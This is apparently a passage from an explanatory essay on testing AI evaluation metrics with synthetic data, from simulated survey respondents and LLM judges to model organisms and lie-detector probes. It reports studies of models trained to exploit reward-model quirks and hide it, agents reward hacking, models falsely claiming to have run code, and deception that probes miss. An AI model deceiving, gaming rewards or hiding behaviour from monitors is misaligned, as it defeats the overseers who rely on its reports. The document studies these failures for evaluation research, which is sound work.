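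Filtering made the planted errors harder to detect, but they were still much easier to detect than real ones. Wang and colleagues measured detection by F1, which combines the share of marked words that are wrong with the share of wrong words that get marked. Two rounds of filtering lowered GPT-5.2's F1 on planted errors from 0.63 to 0.43, and a third made no difference. Its F1 on real errors was 0.05. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a planted error is a local change to clean text, while a real one is tied to the way the model wrote the caption. The mix of error types also differed. For example, 92 planted errors were about camera work, compared with only one real error.

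The models ranked similarly on planted and real errors, with a correlation of 0.856 for F1. The paper concludes that synthetic tests can reflect relative performance in real use. This looks right for the models as a group, but the ranking can still be badly wrong about a particular model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored 0.07 on real errors, but on planted ones GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.09.

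### Agreement has to be checked for each use

Eigler and colleagues cite Deviyani and Diaz (2025), who used text damaged by rules and by language models to study "local metric accuracy", meaning how well a metric works in one particular context. They argue that a metric's accuracy varies with the context, so an overall figure can be a poor guide to a specific use.

In Eigler and colleagues' results, a metric's agreement with human judgement varies widely between tasks. The METEOR setting that agreed best with people on news summaries, with a correlation of 0.712, reached only 0.230 on English to Czech translation. The COMET setting that agreed best on those translations did worse than ROUGE-L on the Czech answers. These changes in how metrics rank against human judgement are unrelated to synthetic data, but a test on damaged text has to reproduce them to be useful, and it can do so on one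 task and fail on another.

The synthetic data alone cannot show which has happened, because the metrics can change consistently with the damage in both cases, as they did for many settings on the summaries. Only human labels from the intended task can show whether the ranking holds there, and Eigler and colleagues accept that a new task or language may still need a small set of them.

That set does not have to rank every metric, because a researcher who has already chosen one using damaged text mainly needs to know whether it is among the best by human judgement. This check would have supported COMET on the English to Czech translations, but it could have shown that the metric that won on the summaries Llama 3.3 damaged with examples ranked fifteenth by human judgement.

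## What goes wrong when a language model writes the synthetic data?

When a formula simulates F or a script damages a text, the designer can see exactly what the generator does. With a language model, the designer supplies only a description, such as "a highly flattering reply" or "answer as a conservative voter", and the model fills in the rest from its training, including what flattery looks like and what conservatives think.

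A hypothesis can therefore enter the data without the designer writing it down. In the earlier composite of F and the praise rate, the assumption that yielding and praise go together was visible in the code. A model asked for "highly flattering" conversations may well write an assistant that both yields to the user and praises them, which introduces the same assumption without any record of it in the designer's files.

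Surveys provide much of the evidence on this problem, because researchers can compare simulated answers with those of real people.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama the profiles of real survey respondents and asked the models to predict each person's answers. The profiles listed characteristics such as age, sex, education and, for Americans, political views. Ten questions came from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries. Each question had roughly 100 respondents.

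The main measure is the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = variation between groups / total variation.

η² is 0 if all groups have the same average and 1 if a person's group fully determines the answer. Chen and colleagues subtract η² for the real answers from η² for the model's answers and call the difference the stereotyping index. Since η² treats answers as numbers, they also use Cramér's V, which measures the association between two sets of categories without numeric codes.

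Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, they explained about 10% among real Americans and 60% to 69% in the models' answers. These are extreme cases. The median stereotyping index was only 0.03 to 0.14 wherever the models reliably produced valid output, but it was positive for every model in both surveys. Associations measured by Cramér's V were also exaggerated, and the larger models were no better than the small one.

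Asking the model for a single best guess may cause part of the exaggeration. Suppose 60% of conservatives and 40% of liberals support a policy, and the two groups are the same size. Politics then explains 4% of the variation in support. A model that gives each profile's most common answer will put every conservative in favour and every liberal against, so politics will explain 100%. But asking for probabilities instead didn't remove the exaggeration. On the US questions, Sonnet 4.6's median index was higher with probabilities (0.104) than with single answers (0.081).

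Chen and colleagues also measured the gap between the most extreme groups on each question. In Sonnet 4.6's single answers, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one in the US survey and 2.5 times in the World Values Survey. The model created some gaps almost entirely. Real education groups differed by less than 5 percentage points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, but the model's differed by 74.

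This doesn't show up in the overall totals. When the models gave probabilities, their combined answers to the US questions closely matched the real distribution, so a designer who checked only the totals would have found nothing wrong.

### Too little variation within groups

*Plausible but Not Valid* compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered questionnaires on work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. Each model received up to 11 facts about a person and answered 68 questions as that person. The models' answers varied too little from one simulated person to the next. For the median model, the standard deviation was 55% of the human figure on questions about performance and 47% on questions about engagement. The stronger tendency to agree mentioned earlier was small and appeared in 29 of the 37 models.

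The simulated employees were also too consistent. Real people may do their assigned tasks well without doing much to help colleagues, but a model tends to make an imagined employee good or bad at both. In the human data, 33% of subscale pairs were too closely related to count as separate traits, compared with an average of 67% in the models' data. The audit also tested seven chains in which one attitude might affect an outcome through another. None had a significant effect in the human data, but four did in the models' pooled answers.

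Because of this excessive consistency, components that are unrelated in real systems might rise together in generated text, which would make a composite index look more coherent than it is. Averaging over several models does not fix this. The average of all 37 models' answers was less like the human data than any single model's answers were.

One of the audit's results seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, because the models didn't exaggerate the differences between groups on average. When the audit changed only one fact in a profile, switching between manager and non-manager moved the answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations. Real managers and non-managers differed by 0.46. For education, the figures were 0.33 for the models and 0.44 for people. Changing the gender moved answers by only 0.06, although the human data showed no gender difference.

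Both results can be right, because η² depends on the spread within groups as well as the distance between them. If two equal-sized groups with bell-shaped distributions of scores differ by 0.46 standard deviations, group membership explains 5% of the variation. Halving the spread within each group without changing the averages raises this to 17%, and widens the gap in the share of people above the midpoint from 18 to 35 percentage points. Too little variation within groups could therefore alone produce a typical exaggeration like Sonnet 4.6's, though not the extreme cases. The two studies also covered different topics, and people's politics may lead to more stereotyping than their jobs.

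### Why an index may fail on real groups

An index that separates simulated groups may fail to separate real ones. A researcher needs about 74 people or texts per group to detect a difference of 0.46 standard deviations 80% of the time in a test at the 5% level. If the synthetic data had half the spread of the real data, the same calculation would give about 19. With 19 real cases per group, the test would detect the difference only about 29% of the time.

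For sample-size calculations, *Plausible but Not Valid* recommends a purely statistical generator, such as a Gaussian copula, which reproduces the distributions and correlations in human data. A simple classifier couldn't distinguish the copula's respondents from real ones, but it identified the respondents generated by each language model almost perfectly. However, a copula can't be used without existing human data.

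According to the audit, language models are good enough for a pilot that tests only the direction of an effect. *This human study did not involve human subjects* gives a reason for caution, citing work by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 156 published experiments with simulated participants. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If one model had both rates, its significant results would have a likelihood ratio of 0.81/0.83, or 0.98, and would be no evidence that an effect is real. The rates differed between models, and some of the human studies may have missed real effects, so the true ratio could be higher.

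### Questions that are valid but easier

Language models can also write the questions that an index uses. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests created by people. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negated statement implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a passage. Both include slightly edited versions of their items to expose models that rely on shortcuts.

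After several rounds of improving the instructions and filters, 72.8% of the generated CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the generated DROP questions met the original guidelines. Sixteen language-technology researchers compared generated and human-written items in random order. They often preferred the generated items, perhaps because they were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely.

Gill and colleagues kept the generated items that one author judged valid and whose answers people agreed on. They then compared five models on the two versions. The table gives accuracy for CondaQA and a word-overlap score for DROP, both out of 100.

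| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The generated DROP questions were much easier for every model, but the models ranked in the same order as on the human-written ones. On CondaQA, GPT-4o rose from last place on the human-written version to first on the generated one, and the rank correlation between the two versions was −0.3. On a stricter CondaQA score, which requires a correct answer for every edited version of a passage, Llama 3.3 fell from 51.2 to 36.4 and from first place to last.

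With only five models, some of the reordering may be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo is also old, and newer models may write harder questions. The more lasting lesson is that the experts' approval did not reveal the change in difficulty.

Easy questions would be a particular problem for F. Huang and Zhang found that pressure changes a model's answers less when those answers are consistent, so a set of easy questions would probably lower F towards zero for every model and hide real differences between them.

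In *SynAE*, Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) evaluate synthetic tests of AI agents by separately measuring whether the tasks are valid, how closely they resemble real tasks and how varied they are. They also run agents on the real and synthetic tasks to compare success rates and rankings. They conclude that no single measure is sufficient.

### Simulated users are too cooperative

A pilot of F might use a language model to play the user who objects. Liu, Yun and colleagues tested how closely simulated users resemble real ones in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026). They took 1,000 real conversations with chatbots, extracted the user's task from each, and had seven simulators pursue the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

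The real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. Six of the simulators were general-purpose models instructed to play a user, and they wrote between 309 and 2,102 words. Simulated users also tended to give far more positive feedback and reveal more about their supposed lives. Liu and colleagues tried adding a detailed persona to three models, and all three then revealed even more.

Liu and colleagues infer that chatbots will look better with simulated users than with real ones. This is plausible, but they compared the users' behaviour, not the chatbots' scores. For F, the most obvious risk is in how the simulated user words the objection. A talkative simulated user told to disagree may add a reason or name another answer. Either would change what F measures, but a fixed script prevents both.

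The seventh simulator, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages and came closer to real behaviour on most measures. But its training data came from one of the two collections that Liu and colleagues used for the test, which gave it an advantage. It also wrote too little, at 90 words per conversation.

### When related models write and score the data

Many indices use a language model as the judge, and the judge may be related to the model that wrote the data. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open models judged pairs of answers in 9,312 trials, and no model judged its own text.

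Awuni and colleagues measured favouritism by comparing how different judges treated the same model family. A strong family wins often whoever the judge is, so they needed to separate favouritism from ability. Comparing how often a judge picks its own family with how often it picks the others doesn't do this, and that measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' ability. Judges gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave it, with an average of 6.7. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

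The size and even the direction of the bias vary between studies. Of the 20 judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own text, nine marked it down, and three showed no measurable bias. In medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote the answers reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard.

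When a language model judges ordinary text, the writing style seems to influence it more than the name of the source. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints. The constraints were chosen from a shared list, so they carried no trace of a model's writing style. The judges showed no preference for their own selections when the source was hidden. Labeling the source brought the bias back, even when the label was false.

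Choosing a judge from another model family may not solve the problem. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. The models did not detectably favour their own text over that of other models (1.9 percentage points, 95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), but they generally favoured model-written text over human text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time.

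If one model writes the texts at every quality level, a constant bonus for its style raises all scores equally and doesn't change their order. The bonus distorts the results when the author changes with the level, for example if people write the poor texts and a model writes the good ones. Suppose a judge can't detect quality but chooses text from its own model family in 56.7% of comparisons instead of 50%. If that family wrote the good texts, they will win a majority of 200 comparisons about 97% of the time. Eigler and colleagues reduced this risk by having the model reword the undamaged texts too.

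When the same model writes and rates the synthetic data, it applies the same idea of the trait in both steps, and this is harder to remove than a bias towards its own text. If a model writes "highly flattering" replies and then rates them for flattery, close agreement may only show that the model is consistent. The index could pass even if the model had no bias towards its own text and people had a different idea of flattery.

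### Controllability and realism

Degli Esposti (2026), in *Calibrating the Instrument*, argues that researchers should test whether a simulated population is controllable before asking whether it is realistic. A simulated population is controllable if the structure its designer plants appears in the output in an orderly and repeatable way. It is realistic if the output resembles what real people or systems produce.

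The experiment used 120 imaginary residents of an invented Italian town, each with a hidden score for trust in the town's government. A DeepSeek model played each resident using a background story that reflected the score, but it did not see the score itself. In role, the model rated its trust in the government from 1 to 10 before and after an official message. The ratings from before the message correlated at about 0.9 with the hidden scores.

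The table shows the average change in trust at the lowest of three randomness settings.

| Message | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| New water pipes, with dates and monitoring | +0.16 |
| The same message in a separate run | +0.15 |
| Routine checks of the water network have begun | +0.11 |
| No message | −0.04 |
| Neighbourhood festival (a placebo) | −0.07 |
| Possible improvements, no details yet | −0.51 |
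| Months of interruptions, no money for repairs | −1.65 |

The placebo had almost no effect, as it should. But the message about possible improvements lowered trust, although Degli Esposti had written it to be weakly positive. Degli Esposti then moved it lower in the expected order and wrote the message about routine checks to take its old place. With the original order, the agreement at the lowest setting had been 0.60, where 1 is perfect, and was not statistically significant. After the changes, the results matched the expected order perfectly at two of the three settings.

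The perfect match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data were used to decide where one message belonged. The replacement message, a fairer test, came out above the no-message condition at all three settings, though only narrowly at one.

Degli Esposti concludes that the original message was at fault, which is plausible because the message promised nothing. But no people read the messages, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the message was badly written or the model misread it. The designer of a flattery pilot would face the same uncertainty if replies labelled "mildly flattering" scored below neutral ones.

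If the generated replies reliably have the planted levels of flattery, an index that fails the pilot is more likely to be at fault than the data. People could check the levels by sorting a sample of replies by flattery without seeing the labels. The designer could also request an unrelated change, such as a more formal tone, and check that the flattery ratings stay the same. The index under test can't be used for these checks, because that would make the pilot circular.

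Results from synthetic data, including the planned sample size, the pass marks and the ranking of models, carry over to real data only if the synthetic data is realistic. Checking whether it is realistic requires comparing it with real outputs.

A generator can be controllable or realistic without being both. The formula that simulates F is perfectly controllable but produces no conversations, while real chat logs are realistic but nobody sets the amount of flattery in them. Control can even conflict with realism. Simulated voters whose politics explains 67% of their views on banks would do very well in a test of whether planted politics shows up in the answers. A strong response to the planted level can therefore be a sign that the data is unrealistic, so the designer also needs to compare the spread within each level with real data.

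## Can a model made to show a trait stand in for one that has it?

A model organism is a real language model that the designer has made to show a trait, which gives the test some control and some realism. The designer checks that the index scores this model higher than the same model without the intervention.

This is closer to a real test than the numerical pilot of F, where the generator recorded each answer as kept or abandoned. A real model told to give way might reply, "You may be right, although most sources do say Canberra", and the scoring program has to classify that reply. It also has to handle refusals, apologies and replies that drift off the question, so an index that passes the numerical pilot can still fail here.

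### Prompting a trait or training it in

The quick way to make a model show a trait is with a system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. The designer chooses how explicit the prompt is. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) used one prompt that named the harmful action, the tool to use and when to use it, and another that gave only a set of values. The explicit prompt was meant to show what could happen if a model had such a goal, not how likely models are to behave that way naturally.

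Training takes more work, but the trait no longer depends on an instruction in the conversation. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a model that exploits the quirks of reward models, the programs that grade replies during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing about 50 such quirks, such as higher scores for replies that recommend films. Then they trained it on pairs of replies, favouring the one that exploited more quirks, and finally they trained it to hide what it was doing. The finished model also exploited five quirks they had left out of the second stage, so its behaviour extended beyond the examples in those pairs.

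The training method affects how easy the trait is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 traits into Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, and had an AI investigator try to identify them. With its best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the trait from documents about it. The overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies only about 31% on models that had learned the same traits from example conversations. An index can therefore look much better or worse depending on how the pilot's models were trained.

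### How Anthropic tested Bloom

Bloom turns a written description of a behaviour into test scenarios. One language model then talks to the model under test, and another scores the conversation. Gupta and colleagues gave each of their ten prompted organisms one quirk, such as defending inanimate objects or growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Bloom ran 50 conversations with each organism and 50 with its unaltered counterpart, and repeated this three times.

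Bloom separated the two models for nine of the ten quirks, using its threshold of 7 out of 10. The table gives approximate rates for four quirks, taken from a chart that Anthropic published when it announced Bloom.

| Quirk | Unaltered model | Organism |
|---|---|---|
| Defending objects | 0% | 68–72% |
| Deferring to users | 0% | 43–45% |
| Writing code that only fits the tests | 39% | 86–87% |
| Self-promotion (Bloom given examples) | 65% | 57% |

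The model told to defer to users reached the threshold in fewer than half of its conversations, so the designer knew only that it should score higher than the baseline.

For self-promotion, the organism scored slightly lower than the unaltered model. If we treat the 150 conversations per model as independent, the gap of 8 percentage points is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Either Bloom couldn't detect self-promotion or the unaltered model promoted itself about as much as the organism did. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the unaltered model promoted itself at a similarly high rate, so the pilot had failed because the designers were wrong about their baseline.

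They had tried to avoid this by using Claude Sonnet 4 as the baseline unless they already knew that it had the quirk, in which case they used Sonnet 3.7. Still, an explanation offered after a failure deserves some suspicion, because a designer can always claim that the baseline already had the trait. Here the claim is easy to check by reading the transcripts, ideally without knowing which model was given the instructions.

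Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 candidate judge models. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for the highest correlation is roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The comparison probably favours the top two judges, because they refined the judging instructions by studying those models' mistakes. Agreement was best at the two ends of the scale, which helps an index that depends on a threshold.

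The model that conducts the conversations made a surprisingly large difference. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios and the judge fixed and had four different models talk to the organisms. The increasingly cheerful organism's average score was about 6 points above the baseline's with most of these models, but only 1 point above it with GPT-5. A researcher who used only GPT-5 might have wrongly concluded that the index was broken. A pass is therefore evidence about the whole set-up, including the model that plays the user, and changing that model calls for a new pilot.

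### The same description on both sides

The report's appendix shows that the model organisms' instructions used the exact behaviour description that Gupta and colleagues gave to Bloom. Hiding the instructions from the judge kept it from reading the answer in them, but the organisms and Bloom still used the same definition of the behaviour.

The pilot can't test whether a description captures the trait, because the organism, the test situations and the judging all depend on that description. For example, if the description of flattery mentions only compliments, the organism will give compliments, Bloom will generate situations that invite them, and the judge will count them. The index will separate the two models perfectly but miss any model that flatters by agreeing with everything.

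The validation is only partly circular. The scenarios could have failed to bring out the behaviour, or the judge could have failed to recognise it, and with GPT-5 the separation nearly vanished. The hand-scored transcripts are an independent check on the judge, but they don't test the definition if the people scoring them follow the same description.

### Obedience as a rival cause

A model prompted to show a trait does so because it is following an instruction that the baseline model lacks. An index that measured obedience rather than the trait would therefore also distinguish the two models.

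von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found this problem in probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it is telling the truth. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They measured how often a probe rated a true answer above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

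At first, each answer was paired with the system prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the flat-earther's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues then placed the true and false answers under the same character's prompt. In a further test, only the false answer followed an instruction. For example, when the user asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the choices were "(13)" and "[11]".

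| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same prompt | True answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, including cases where the model must answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes score well when the two answers have different prompts, but do worse than guessing when the answers share one. The third still works with a shared prompt but fails badly when truth and obedience conflict. The last probe is von Klinski and colleagues' own. They designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score in the final column is unsurprising. Its result with the shared prompt is better evidence that it works.

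A flattery index that uses only text could have a similar problem. A model told to flatter may do it in a stock, exaggerated way, and an index that responds to the exaggeration will pass the pilot test.

### Is the positive case really positive?

A deeper objection is that the label itself may be wrong. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't have enough clear examples of strategic deception to test tools meant to detect it. Strategic deception means that an AI system systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something, and the usual examples may not fit that description.

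A model trained to show a trait may have learned only a conditioned reflex. Smith and colleagues mention a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. It may do this without any aim concerning what Alice believes, much as an opossum can play dead without a theory about its predator.

A model that appears to deceive may also be role-playing. In one test scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and face. The lie may therefore not have been deception, just as novelists don't deceive their readers when a character lies. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

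The third possibility is that the prompt changed the model's belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They think the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim was an honest mistake.

How much this objection matters for an index depends on whether the trait is a behaviour or a motive. Smith and colleagues leave sycophancy out of their argument because researchers can measure it from behaviour. The objection mostly doesn't apply to F if F is understood as a measure of giving way. But if flattery means trying to please the user, a model organism that gives way on command may not be an example of flattery.

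Smith and colleagues assess five ways around the problem and think each helps without solving it. Researchers could look for statements the model knows to be false, which are easier to produce than strategic deception, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could take labels from the model's written reasoning, which is convincing when the model states a plan to deceive. But these labels miss any deception the model doesn't write down, and future models may write down less. Real cases from models at work offer more evidence, because actions can reveal beliefs, but these cases also have more possible explanations. A detector developed on simple cases might also work on serious ones, but nobody can confirm this without some serious cases to test it on.

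The remaining option is to train the belief into a model. The researcher then has to check that the model holds the belief and hasn't just learned what to say.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They examined seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

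They then trained 13 organisms of their own, keeping only training conversations in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One kind believed the user was female, or male in another version, but denied knowing the user's gender. To test the belief indirectly, they gave these organisms tasks such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective's form depends on the speaker's gender. Organisms built on the older of two Qwen models applied the trained gender in 60% of such tasks, and those built on the newer one in 78%. An earlier organism from another team, trained to treat the user as female, still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

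Cooney and colleagues admit that this kind of checking is circular in its own way. Showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only use model organisms whose lies are detectable somehow, which excludes the hardest cases.

### From instructed lies to spontaneous ones

An instructed trait is usually obvious, and a spontaneous one may be weak. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on a set of deceptive replies. Most came from models told to deceive, but a few came from the same models without that instruction. The probe looked excellent on the whole set, scoring 0.98 for Llama 3.3 70B on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

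They then split the replies and compared each deceptive one with a truthful reply to the same scenario. The probes scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed lies and between 0.53 and 0.72 on spontaneous ones, depending on the model and training data. At the working threshold, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

This did not show in the overall score because only 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive replies were spontaneous. A detector that caught 99% of the instructed lies and 2% of the spontaneous ones would still catch 95% overall.

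Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. In one scenario, a religious leader asks an AI system whether its donation shipments are safe. The reply labeled deceptive admits that explosives got through undetected, in almost the same words as the truthful reply, so a detector could reasonably miss it. Some of the drop may therefore come from doubtful labels, but the score of 0.98 is still a poor guide to how well the detector catches spontaneous lies.

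Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, got a more encouraging result with Llama 3.1 70B. The spontaneous lies came from scenarios that gave the model a motive to deceive but no instruction to do so. Probes were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of theShare of lies and the share of honest replies classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The best probe trained on instructed lies scored 89% on spontaneous ones, slightly below the 93% of a probe trained on spontaneous lies. Training on spontaneous lies and testing on instructed ones gave 98%.

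The gap was much larger when the probe also had to identify the type of lie. After training on instructed lies, it recognised 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. After training on spontaneous lies, it recognised 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also works on obvious cases. The study covers only one model, and its filtering may have removed the kind of borderline reply that troubled Hollinsworth and colleagues.

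### Are organisms still useful for comparing methods?

One can accept all this and still argue that organisms are useful for comparing methods. Even if a prompted lie isn't quite a lie, two detectors tested on the same prompted lies can be compared on the same task. Cooney and colleagues use their own set of prompted lies mainly for comparison, and Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools.

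The argument holds only if the ranking carries over, and Cooney and colleagues' results show that it might not. They compared the balanced accuracy of three detectors on prompted lies and on their trained model organisms.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

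Of the three detectors, the one that ranked last on prompted lies ranked first on trained ones. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained organisms, higher than all three detectors, but the comparison was unfair because Cooney and colleagues had selected for organisms that revealed their beliefs in that reasoning.

Training wasn't the only reason for the drop. When Cooney and colleagues used system prompts instead of training to create the organisms with a hidden belief about gender, the first two detectors still did little better than guessing. They apparently couldn't detect that sort of lie, whether it came from training or a prompt. The third scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably explains its decline.

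Part of the drop may also be due to misplaced thresholds. The probe on the reply had a balanced accuracy of only 0.52, but it still rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest answer about 75% of the time, which is well above chance.

Results from model organisms can carry over to models that have the trait naturally. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests for a hidden behaviour by briefly training a small part of a model on blatant examples of it. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster. The method worked on five of the team's own organisms and on seven from AuditBench that had passed a check for clearly showing their trait.

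They then tried it on two models with behaviours nobody had deliberately given them. Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. With 5% of the trainable parameters, Qwen made false claims at 64% of the level that full training produced. For two control behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

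The method worked on both natural cases, but the best settings changed. Most of the purpose-built organisms stood out when Kane and colleagues trained 3% to 10% of the parameters, while Gemma stood out from two other models at 15% to 25%. The researchers also knew in advance which behaviours to look for, which an auditor might not.

As with hallucinations, natural cases are often too scarce to replace planted ones. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a search for reward hacking, or cheating on the stated goal, by AI agents doing research. The agents rarely cheated when told not to, and the cheating was of only a few types. The test set combines 41 natural cases with 128 that the researchers planted. If a monitor caught about half of the 41, the 95% interval for its true detection rate would run from about 35% to 65%. That interval is narrow enough to reveal a collapse like the one Hollinsworth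 and colleagues found, but too wide to detect a modest decline.

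## What happened when the same measures moved from synthetic data to real models?

Sebastian Cochinescu published three papers in 2026 that tested a set of measures on synthetic data and then on small open models. In each, he added a behaviour meant to make a chatbot more believable: a style that develops with experience, a preference for people it knows, or honest expressions of doubt. A program wrapped around an unchanged language model produces the behaviour, and fixed formulas score it.

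### A style that develops with experience

In the first paper, the program keeps a hidden state of 12 numbers, six for style and six for topics. At every turn it takes in a few items from a simulated stream of experience, preferring those that suit its current state, and the state moves slightly towards them. The language model then writes several replies, and the program picks one that is new and fits the state.

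Cochinescu measures novelty as 1 minus the share of word pairs in a reply that the agent has already used. Consistency is 1 minus the distance between the style of a reply and the average style of the agent's earlier replies. Style means sentence length, vocabulary variety and the use of small words such as "of" and "but". The system has to beat simpler systems on both measures. One of these simpler systems is the plain model with its randomness turned up until its novelty matches the system's, so that the comparison of consistency is fair.

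The third measure, divergence, is the drift described earlier between twins, which are agents that start out identical. Twins with the same history differ only by a little random noise. The program asks both twins the same questions, measures how far apart their styles are, and subtracts an estimate of the measurement noise. Cochinescu predicted the divergence curve by simulating the hidden states without any text, and fixed the prediction before generating replies.

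| Feature of the curve | Prediction | Synthetic | First large real run | Final real run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that rise | 0.972 | 1.000 | 1.000 | No verdict |
| Shape | Levels off | Levels off | Accelerates | Levels off |
| Divergence halfway, relative to the end | 0.558 | 0.662 | 0.434 | 1.33 |
| Different histories against the same history | 3.25 times | 1.87 times | No ratio (division by zero) | Difference of 0.003 |

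All four features passed on the synthetic data, although the interval for the ratio of 1.87 was wide enough to include no effect. The real runs were shorter, which raised the predicted halfway figure to 0.772.

The synthetic results had already suggested a problem with consistency. The next table shows the full system's score minus each simpler system's score. The synthetic figures are differences between medians.

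| Comparison | Synthetic | Final real run |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, against a model with little randomness | +0.422 | +0.073 |
| Novelty, against choosing replies only for consistency | +0.101 | +0.023 |
| Consistency, against a random model of equal novelty | −0.033 | −0.006 |
| Consistency, against choosing replies only for novelty | +0.015 | +0.001 |
| Consistency, against a state reset at every turn | −0.027 | +0.028 |

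The full system was slightly less consistent than the random model of equal novelty, and their score ranges overlapped heavily. Cochinescu attributed this to the ceiling effect described earlier. That may be right, but the scores were only about 0.6 out of 1, so the limit would have to come from the stand-in's style and not from the scale. Either way, half of the joint criterion had no support, and the four curve features alone would not have shown this.

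### Did the hidden state reach the text?

The first real model was a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Novelty rose as expected, but consistency didn't, and the twins' styles diverged no more than measurement noise would explain. The hidden states had diverged inside the program, but this had no visible effect on the replies.

This could happen because the model received only the current question and a written instruction based on the hidden state, such as a request for longer sentences. It didn't receive the earlier conversation, so if it didn't follow the instruction, the history couldn't affect its style.

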